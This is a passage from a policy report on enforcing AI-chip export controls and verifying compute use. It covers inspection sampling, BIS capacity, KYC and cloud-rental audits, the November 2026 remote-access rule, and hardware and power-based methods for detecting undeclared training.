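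### How many chips to check

Inspectors can detect a large diversion by checking only a small sample. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on a list is missing, and an inspector picks n chips from the list at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − f of being a chip that is present, so the chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% are missing, 59 checks give:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%

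| Share of chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 37% | 7 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, so 59 work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. The 37% in the table is the share of Megaspeed's recorded imports that Nvidia's inventory did not account for. Seven serial numbers drawn from a complete list of those imports would very probably have included a missing chip, though that chip might only have been in storage.

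A clean result is less informative when few chips are missing. A company that had diverted 1% of its chips, or 1,000 from a fleet of 100,000, would pass a 59-chip inspection 55% of the time.

The formula depends on three assumptions:

- **The list is honest and complete.** The inspector has to draw from records of what the company received. Drawing from the chips in the room would never reveal a missing one.
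- **The inspector chooses at random.** If the company can influence the choice, or learns of it early enough to prepare, the percentages no longer apply.
- **Nobody can copy a chip's identity.** With movable stickers, one real server could stand in for many missing ones.

Chips also tend to go missing a whole server or rack at a time. Checking 59 chips in the same 72-chip rack is little better than checking one, so the inspector should pick each of the 59 from a different server or rack.

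The sample size also determines how much work return requests create for the owner. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where the replacement rate was about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips replaces about 450 a year, and 59 return requests would add 13% to that workload. An operator with 10,000 chips replaces only about 45, so the same 59 requests would more than double its workload.

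### Undeclared sites: the lesson from Iraq

Even a perfect inspection can miss items that were left off the list. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared but failed to detect its secret nuclear-weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's reliance on mechanical, site-by-site inspections. More sampling at the declared sites would not have helped, because if everything on the list is where it should be, f is zero and inspectors will find nothing missing however many items they check.

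The IAEA later adopted a "state-level approach", in which it uses a wide range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities to decide what to inspect. UN inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at Iraqi missile-engine test stands, but cameras can only monitor sites that inspectors already know about.

An undeclared AI site could be a cluster of chips that never entered the registry, perhaps because a shell company bought them before the registry existed. Every declared data centre in a country could pass inspection while such a cluster ran nearby. To find it, investigators would need evidence from outside the registry, such as mismatched customs records, electricity use, satellite images or an informant.

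### BIS's inspectors

BIS has few people for this work. Its head, Kessler, told Congress that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The table combines his figures with the agency totals in Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
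| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. It recorded 2,988 end-use checks over those two years, or about 1,500 a year, covering all kinds of controlled products. That is roughly 125 checks a year for each person abroad, although agents based in the United States did some of them. At that rate, 65 officials could do about 8,000 checks a year.

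Coverage of China is particularly thin. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of almost 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because most US exports are outside BIS's jurisdiction. But BIS also failed to carry out 23 of the 642 checks it had selected since 2020, and its managers learned of this only from the auditors.

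The way BIS chooses shipments to check also limits what it can learn. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General audited checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years. About 20% of the 676 checks ended in an unfavourable or unverified rating, which BIS cited as evidence that the checks work. The specialists had picked shipments that looked risky, so the 20% figure cannot be applied to all shipments. Estimating the overall share that went astray would require a random sample.

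The auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush. BIS could use the sampling formula to get a less arbitrary starting point once it had decided how large a diversion it wanted to be able to detect.

### Private auditors

Private inspectors could do much of this work. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that importers of certain goods, including AI chips, hire a BIS-accredited auditor. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and new specialist firms could all apply for accreditation. Auditors would make random site visits and report signs of diversion to BIS. BIS would approve the auditors' plans and could penalise firms that did not follow them. Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the programme.

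He also estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months, provided that larger sites got more visits. The cost would be about $2.5 million a year:

$2.5 million ÷ (70 × 12) ≈ $3,000 per inspection

That seems low for a visit that might include international travel and attestation tests. But even at ten times the price, the programme would cost $25 a year per chip, and the chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

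Small sites are a more serious problem. Suppose auditors chose sites at random, with a probability proportional to each site's number of chips. In six months they would make 420 visits for every million chips. A site with 7,000 chips would have a 95% chance of at least one visit, but a site with 1,000 would have only a 34% chance. Smugglers could respond by spreading their purchases over many small sites.

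The proposal also creates a conflict of interest, because the importer hires the auditor. An auditor who reports diversion may lose that customer and put off others, and an importer that is diverting chips will look for a lenient firm. The "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment illustrates this risk. BIS's power to penalise auditors is useful only if BIS finds out about bad audits.

BIS could repeat a random sample of the audits itself. If 5% of the audits were false, repeating 59 of them would give it a 95% chance of catching at least one false audit, assuming its own inspectors were not fooled. It could also assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, so that importers could not choose a lenient one. Both measures would use some of the BIS staff time that private auditors would save.

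## Checking who buys and who rents AI chips

Sellers and cloud providers deal with customers directly, so they are better placed than inspectors to find out who controls or uses AI chips. Their checks on a customer's identity, owners and plans are called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking.

### Tracing the owner

Most exporters' KYC checks are mainly paperwork, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The seller collects the customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and financial statements, and sometimes compares them with a business registry. For high-risk orders, Avellar and Grunewald would have the seller go further:

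1. Obtain the full ownership structure, up to the people who ultimately own or control the company, and the names of its directors and top executives.
2. Ask what the chips are for and at which addresses they will run.
3. Screen all the names against US government lists, such as the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists and the list of military end users.
4. Resolve any warning signs and send BIS a standard form confirming the result.

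Suppose the buyer is a Malaysian company. The registry shows that it is owned by a Singaporean holding company, whose only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands, where outsiders usually cannot look up the owners. Searching the lists for the Malaysian company's name would find nothing. The seller has to ask who owns the British Virgin Islands company, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign. Megaspeed's ownership passed through a similar chain.

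Commercial software can search company filings for such links, but it can find only those in its database, and a nominee who holds shares for someone else may look like the real owner. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate even the fuller check as only moderately effective.

### Comparing the order with the buyer

A second check is whether the buyer could plausibly use what it has ordered. An auditor compares the declared use with registry filings, annual reports and other public records. A small biology laboratory that wants thousands of chips, for example, would have to explain why it needs them. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as low in effectiveness, because a smuggler can set up or buy a company in a suitable line of business. The check also works poorly for some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons design, which may not need much computing power.

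Access to electricity is harder to fake. An order for 10,000 B200s needs about 20.9 megawatts of IT power, or 29 megawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. A buyer that has leased 5 megawatts can power about 1,700 of them. The seller can ask for the lease and the power contract and confirm them with the landlord and the utility. However, a buyer could show the same genuine lease to three suppliers and order a full set of chips from each. Each order would look reasonable on its own, and only someone with all three suppliers' records would notice the duplication.

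Sellers should also watch for requests that do not suit the declared location, such as one for an unusual server configuration. BIS's guidance also warns sellers not to have their sales staff discourage customers from discussing what the goods are for.

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing sellers to find out whether they carry out these KYC checks. A seller would file a report on every customer that bought more than a set number of chips in 12 months. Sellers could fail to report a customer, so BIS would automatically compare the reports with export licences and shipping records and flag any large buyer without a report.

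These checks can stop a sale to a listed company, a careless front company or a buyer with nowhere to put the chips, but they don't cover what happens after delivery. Gigabyte had export permits for the rack that later turned up in Shanghai, and its contract barred resale. A buyer who is honest at the time of sale can also change owners or customers later.

### Renting instead of buying

Rented chips can be in a lawful location, but it may still be unclear who is using them. Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips abroad. However, BIS could limit this as a condition of an export licence, and Americans could need a licence to help train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

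The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia in March with suitcases of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, or about 2,400 chips at eight per server. Carrying drives can be faster than sending very large datasets over the internet, and anyone monitoring network traffic would have missed the transfer.

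Large technology companies rent on a much bigger scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. More recently, Singh reported in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, had claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If so, the companies could have rented the chips abroad or obtained smuggled ones in China, and knowing the chip model is not enough to tell which.

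Renting also avoids limits on quantity. Chinese buyers of the H200 reportedly face a cap of 75,000 chips per customer, but no such cap applied to cloud rentals, even of Blackwell chips.

### Between 670,000 and 9 million

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) sets an upper limit on Chinese rentals by subtracting from Epoch AI's count of chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025.

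| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million |
| Remove sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips | about 16 million |
| Remove capacity that cloud providers have set aside for US frontier laboratories | about 11 million |
| Sort out Epoch AI's "Other" category | about 9 million |

The last two steps are the least certain, because neither the laboratories' rentals nor the members of "Other" are fully known. The result also includes compute that anyone could rent, including banks, universities and start-ups worldwide, so Chinese companies could have 9 million H100e only if they were renting all of it.

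The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from press reports of Chinese companies' rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's simulation gave about 1 million. Both are at least as large as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000. China had 1.86 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Rentals of 670,000 H100e would add 36% to that and make up about a quarter of the new total. According to Singh, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates a similar share for the end of 2026 and expects a third by the end of 2027.

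Cloud providers could replace these estimates with real figures, but if they track the Chinese share, they do not publish it. As far as King knows, they do not give it to the US government either. Outsiders have no good substitute, because neither sales data nor satellite images identify a cloud provider's customers. Some providers may not know the Chinese share themselves, because a Chinese company can rent through a Singaporean subsidiary or from a reseller of cloud capacity.

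### The May 2026 guidance and the remote-access bills

Before restricting rentals, BIS had to clarify its rules on purchases. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left it unclear whether the older requirement still applied.

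It had not, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), posted on 31 May. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) said the licence requirement also applied to servers and other products containing the chips.

Nobody has said how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought during the year of doubt, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Nvidia told Reuters the guidance changed nothing for it, because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. That makes large direct sales by Nvidia less likely, but we can infer little from it about sales by resellers. BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had, so the guidance did not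 force anyone to disclose past purchases.

The guidance also did not restrict rentals. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia that could not buy a server could still rent one from another company there. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by giving BIS power over remote access that threatens US national security or foreign policy. Representative Michael Lawler introduced it in the House and Senator McCormick in the Senate. The House had passed the bill by mid-November 2026, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

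### The November 2026 rule

BIS acted before Congress did, issuing an interim final rule that has been in force since 19 November. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

The rule regulates the chips that provide the service, not the service itself. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the duties below. In the table, "Chinese customer" means any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

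| Who | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Supplier of advanced chips to any foreign data centre | Get a licence if it knows the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance to or for a Chinese customer; keep records of the site's KYC checks |
| Data centre that already served such a customer | Get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue |
| Data centre that takes on such a customer later | Get BIS's authorisation, even for chips it has already installed |
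| Exporter to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Get a licence, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States |
| Exporter using that exemption | Report each month the parties, their parents, the destination, the product and the quantity |

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, except for transactions between pre-approved companies.

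An H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 B200s, which fill just over four racks. Such a cluster needs only 0.6 to 1.1 megawatts of IT power, too little for a satellite search to find. DeepSeek's V3 training run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take about five months on 760 chips of the same speed. A customer who stays below the threshold can therefore still train a capable model, but more slowly.

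Several provisions deal with obvious ways around the threshold. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot split a customer's cluster between two linked buildings. The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese one, so renting through a foreign intermediary does not avoid it. Holland & Knight reads the rule as presuming that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data centre will not disclose enough about its customers' owners.

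The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos to users, is harder to police. Computing power used exclusively for these systems does not count if the required party files a report with BIS. A customer list cannot show whether a cluster runs a recommender or trains a language model, so checking the exemption requires evidence of what the cluster is running.

The rule seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals. BIS ended the Data Center Validated End User programme's inventory and reporting duties when it abolished the programme, though it could put similar duties into individual licences.

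According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says its 2023 restriction always covered chips supplied on behalf of a Chinese company, including chips for a data centre where that company would use more than half the computing power, and that firms that read the restriction more narrowly should report their violations. On this reading, the Singaporean company that rented all 2,000 of its H100s to a firm in Shanghai may have needed a licence from the start, if it bought them for that purpose. BIS's claim is hard to reconcile with its older advice that providing computing capacity was not an export.

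### How governments and Nvidia responded

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised measures to protect China's interests. The Southeast Asian governments were more accommodating. The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* cites an Institute for Progress forecast that about 75% of China's overseas AI computing will be in their region by the end of 2026. These governments therefore have the most to lose from a dispute with Washington.

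Malaysia has directed operators that use chips of five nanometres or below to follow the US rule, The Rakyat Post reports. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records. A host government may know less about the data centres on its territory than the company that supplied their chips. Thailand's vice commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, promised to scrutinise importers of high-end chips but warned that new projects without US approval might never be finished. Singapore plans to negotiate trusted access for its companies.

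Nvidia's reaction had the most immediate effect. The rule allows licensed exports, but *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a Financial Times story carried by CNA, reports that Dell and Super Micro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment. An executive at a cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence during the 90 days. BIS now has an FAQ on the rule on its website.

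### Auditing how much each customer gets

KYC checks establish who a cloud customer is. An auditor who wants to know how much computing power the customer has must look at the provider's records. Avellar and Grunewald call this a compute provisioning audit. The provider compiles its cluster allocation logs and bills for each customer, and calculates:

computing work = peak operations per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

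Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Suppose a customer rents 750 H100s for 90 days and uses them at 40% of their 16-bit peak:

0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.776 million × 750 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is almost a quarter of what Meituan needed to train LongCat 2.0. If the provider has not measured utilisation, it can assume a standard value or infer one from power use. An auditor who assumed 40% utilisation when it was actually 20% would calculate twice the real amount of compute.

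The November rule is easier to audit because its threshold concerns the computing power available at one time, so the auditor needs only the number and type of chips assigned to the customer. The key document is therefore the allocation log, and a provider could try to hide a customer by leaving it out. To catch this, the auditor can add up the chips assigned to all customers and compare the total with the number installed. If a provider has 10,000 chips and its logs account for 6,000, the other 4,000 should be idle, and their power use should be low enough to confirm this.

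A more serious weakness is that customers can split rentals between unrelated providers. A company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten providers has 7,000, but each provider records a customer below the threshold. If the sites do not operate as a single pool, the rule may not treat them as linked. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about customers, as American financial institutions do to detect suspicious patterns. Even then, someone has to recognise that ten accounts under different company names have the same owner, so the audits depend on good KYC checks.

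### Privacy, delays and lost customers

Allocation logs and bills can reveal when a company is preparing a large training run, even though they do not contain its data or models. Customers may not want a foreign government or a rival cloud company to know that. An independent auditor could limit the disclosure by examining the full records and reporting only the customers above the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald would also confine the audits to large customers in high-risk countries. The bills already exist, so much of the added expense is likely to come from tracing who owns each customer.

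The commercial losses are already visible. Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company, had planned to lease advanced computing power to ByteDance. After the new rule and Nvidia's halt, some of the project's bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit, and ByteDance may drop the deal, the Financial Times reported. Some of this loss is intended, since the customer was Chinese. The rule is not meant to delay servers for a Thai hospital or a Malaysian bank, and such delays come more from slow and uncertain licensing than from the checks.

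Rented computing power amounts to between 670,000 and 1 million H100e, if King and ChinaTalk are right. This should be much easier to cut off than the supply from smuggled chips, because a provider can close an account in a day, while nobody has a practical way to recover a server from Shenzhen. But customers who lose their rentals will look for replacements, such as Huawei chips, smuggled Nvidia chips or many small rentals below the threshold, so China's computing power will fall by less than the number of cancelled contracts suggests.

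BIS reviews licence applications for these data centres case by case, so it could allow some rentals on condition that the provider reports how many chips each Chinese customer rents. This would give the US government its first direct count of at least part of the Chinese share.

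## Checking what a cluster is used for

The November rule exempts clusters that run only recommender systems. Some proposed AI agreements would restrict large training runs but allow inference (running a finished model for users). Enforcing either requires knowing what the chips are computing. Satellite images are little help, because data centres draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat whether they are training a model or answering chatbot questions.

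Power use is also a poor guide to how much work the chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

A large training run leaves one distinctive trace in a site's electricity use. About once a second, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, pause to exchange results and start again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested software that looks for this rhythm in the simulated power draw of a data centre. The software recognised at least 96% of five-minute recordings of training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two power readings a second, which an electricity bill does not provide, so someone would have to install a suitable meter on the site's power supply.

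An operator could disguise the rhythm by making the training irregular. The best disguise escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed 93–267% more computation to produce a model of the same quality. A large enough energy store could also hide the rhythm by smoothing out the power draw. Nobody has yet tested the detection method on a real data centre, where other equipment with a similar cycle could cause false alarms.

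### Provider records and chip telemetry

A cloud provider's records show which customer had which chips, and for how long. The capacity audits that Avellar and Grunewald propose rely on these records. But a booking for 750 chips looks the same whether the customer trains a model or serves one.

The chips' built-in sensors are more informative. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected nine readings a second, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, from nine types of Nvidia chip. It used 1,404 runs of various programs to teach a classifier to tell training from other uses, and the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. The readings contain no code, training data or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and collecting them does not slow the chips.

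Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 types of disguise, each on a classifier that had never seen it. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, but was between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. The classifier mistook about 3% of other work for training, so a provider with 10,000 legitimate non-training jobs would get about 300 false alarms. The provider could reduce them by requiring stronger evidence, but would then miss more training.

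Whether anyone can trust the readings depends on who controls them. A customer who rents chips usually cannot change what the provider sees, but the owner of a data centre could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that a government that distrusts the owner would need chips that protect their readings from tampering.

### Measuring current outside the chip

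A separate sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. Training is recognizable mainly because each step ends with an update to the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

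They then disguised training as inference in four ways. The classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model, but adding a rule specifically for detecting the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach. He recorded the current a GPU drew during permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different, so the software needed no examples of cheating. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000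 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to ignore isolated alarms or look for patterns across many chips.

The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A verifier would notice that failure immediately. It would be more dangerous if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, because the software might then treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happened later. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely. Kimpson used a small model and did not test the method against an operator who adapts to the detector.

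Even a perfect classifier might not provide the information needed to apply the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules, partly because models can now gain ability from extra computation while they are in use. In reinforcement learning, a model also spends much of its training generating answers, which is the same kind of computation as serving users. The recommender exemption depends on a different distinction, between kinds of model, which these experiments did not focus on.

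### Traffic between chips and out of the building

Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would log a random sample of this traffic, so that a verifier could check whether it fits the declared work. Such logs could contain sensitive data, and the operator would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the keys. The fastest links between chips are also hard to tap. Their hardware is proprietary or packaged with the chips, so manufacturers would have to redesign it.

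Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic between groups of chips rather than reading it. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a slow outside connection that can carry text but is too slow for efficient training across many groups. This would require on-site inspectors and minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to the operator's code. It would become less effective as developers learn to train models over slow links.

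*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. A device would calculate a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving the cluster. The verifier would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier could pick hashes at random and have the operator send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it against the declared work. As with site inspections, a random sample is enough. If an operator falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

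This device is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving over the network, but it would not stop an operator from training a secret model inside the cluster. Guards would also have to watch the doors for people carrying data in or out. The engineers who carried hard drives into Malaysia in 2025 would have bypassed the device. Cankaya and colleagues have designed it but not built it. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

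### Logs kept by the chip

Much of this research goes back to Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a three-part scheme. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep records that prove how they trained the model with those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build a large cluster outside the system. If an inspector found a snapshot that matched no training record, the developer would have to explain it.

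Baker and colleagues describe a more detailed version, in which the chip signs a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. In principle, this shows most clearly what a chip has done. Some of the necessary security features exist, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot project to test AI models confidentially.

But according to the same paper, current chips probably could not withstand attacks by a determined state. It cites an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after they have made the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

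A secure processor next to the AI chip could perform some of the same checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists what such a device could monitor. Access to the chip's memory would reveal the most, including the structure of the model. Power readings would reveal less but are hard to falsify without physical changes. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

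### Re-running a sample of the declared work

A verifier can also rerun part of the computation the operator says it did. For training, the verifier starts from one saved copy of the model, runs the declared code on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. For inference, it checks whether the declared model gives the recorded answers. The operator has to supply the model, code and data, though it may be possible to keep them on a secure computer whose contents inspectors can't read.

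Results rarely match exactly, even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change the result. A computer that rounded the result of each addition to a whole number would get 1,000 from (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4, but 1,001 from 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4). According to *LLM-42* (2026), this is why language models can give different answers to the same question even when the random choices are fixed. Widely used programs for running models, such as vLLM and SGLang, have recently added modes that avoid the problem.

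*DiFR* (2025) tolerates small differences instead. The verifier repeats the inference with the same random numbers as the provider, so an honest provider's answers closely match the verifier's, while a changed model or setting produces noticeably different ones. *DiFR* concludes that this is already practical, but its tests did not cover speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a program drafts several words ahead and the main model checks them.

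Checking an answer takes less computing time than producing it, because the verifier already has the full text and can process all the words at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that models process text 3–10 times faster this way than by generating it word by word. Checking 1% of answers would therefore take roughly 0.1–0.3% of the original computing time.

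Re-running declared work can expose a false declaration, but it cannot find undeclared work. To look for undeclared work, the verifier has to compare the declared work with what the cluster could have done.

### How much undeclared work could fit

The verifier can calculate the cluster's possible operations with the same formula as in an audit of a cloud customer's computing power. Subtracting the declared work gives an upper limit on what the operator could be hiding:

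undeclared work ≤ possible operations − declared operations

Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s for 90 days and declares a single training run of 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the cluster could have done:

10,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 7.776 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That leaves 0.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 9%. This equals about 2 million chip-hours, or 70% of the chip-hours DeepSeek needed to train V3 on chips with the same peak speed.

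The answer also depends heavily on the assumed utilisation.

| Utilisation | Possible operations | Room for undeclared work |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | Almost none |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.3 × 10²⁵ (9%) |
| 50% | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ (27%) |
| 60% | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ (39%) |

An honest operator with inefficient software might reach only 36% utilization and need the whole 90 days for the declared run. Another operator could submit the same declaration, reach 50%, finish the run in about 65 days, and have enough time left to train a model like Meituan's LongCat 2.0.

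Baker and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilisation, so that nobody can hide work by being more efficient than expected. They note that 50% is already common in training, but if verifiers assumed that figure, an honest operator at 36% would seem to be hiding about a quarter of its capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators improve their software, and checking whether the chips' power use fits the declared work. Verifiers must also watch for padding, where an operator declares calculations that it never ran or did not need.

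A power meter narrows the range less than one might expect. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia A100s and found a 25-fold spread, mostly due to the number format. An operator could therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saved on something else. Suppose the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and takes up a share h of the machine's capacity, while the hidden work uses 8-bit numbers, which the A100 processes twice as fast. Their measurements then give two limits on the hidden work, as a multiple of the machine's 16-bit capacity:

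energy limit ≈ 2.13 × h + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The lower of the two limits applies. The worst case for the verifier is h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. The verifier could not then use the meter to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the machine could have done in 16-bit operations. This is a cautious upper bound that assumes every uncertainty favours the operator, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41%. The bound falls to 5.9% only under the strictest conditions, when the verifier can re-run the declared work and observe how the chips were operating.

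Whether verifiers can leave about 5% of a cluster's computation unaccounted for depends on the cluster's size. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that accounting for more than 95% of computation would probably make secret training infeasible with current methods. But 5% of a year's computation on 100,000 chips is 44 million chip-hours, about 16 times what DeepSeek used for V3. The operator would struggle to use those hours efficiently if they were scattered among other jobs, but verifiers of large clusters would still need a much smaller margin.

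### What the main proposals consider ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that tap network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They think these three could start with relatively little preparation, because large AI projects involve hundreds of employees who might notice a violation. For example, they suggest that staff regularly visit an office run by the verifier, so that an employer who monitors their computers cannot tell who has reported something. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They warn that violators will probably be able to evade the technical layers until there is much more research and testing.

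Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion. They expect most of the methods they examined to need years of development, but argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Governments could send inspectors to count chips and install cameras now, while engineers work on less intrusive methods.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and are more confident about sites already under supervision than about hidden ones. Their preferred system combines inspectors, cameras, sensors, chip features and re-running computations. If doubts remain, the inspectors can have the power cut. Much of the authors' confidence rests on this option, but a shutdown prevents a violation without establishing what the chips were doing. They also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which may determine whether inspectors could order a shutdown.

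The 2026 experiments fill some of the gaps that Baker and colleagues identified, especially in the use of power measurements. The external-sensor tests used a single chip, though, and the whole-site results come from simulations. The findings are encouraging for a cloud provider that wants to monitor its customers, but they do not yet show that a government could rely on such sensors to monitor another state.

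### Could rival states check each other without exposing secrets?

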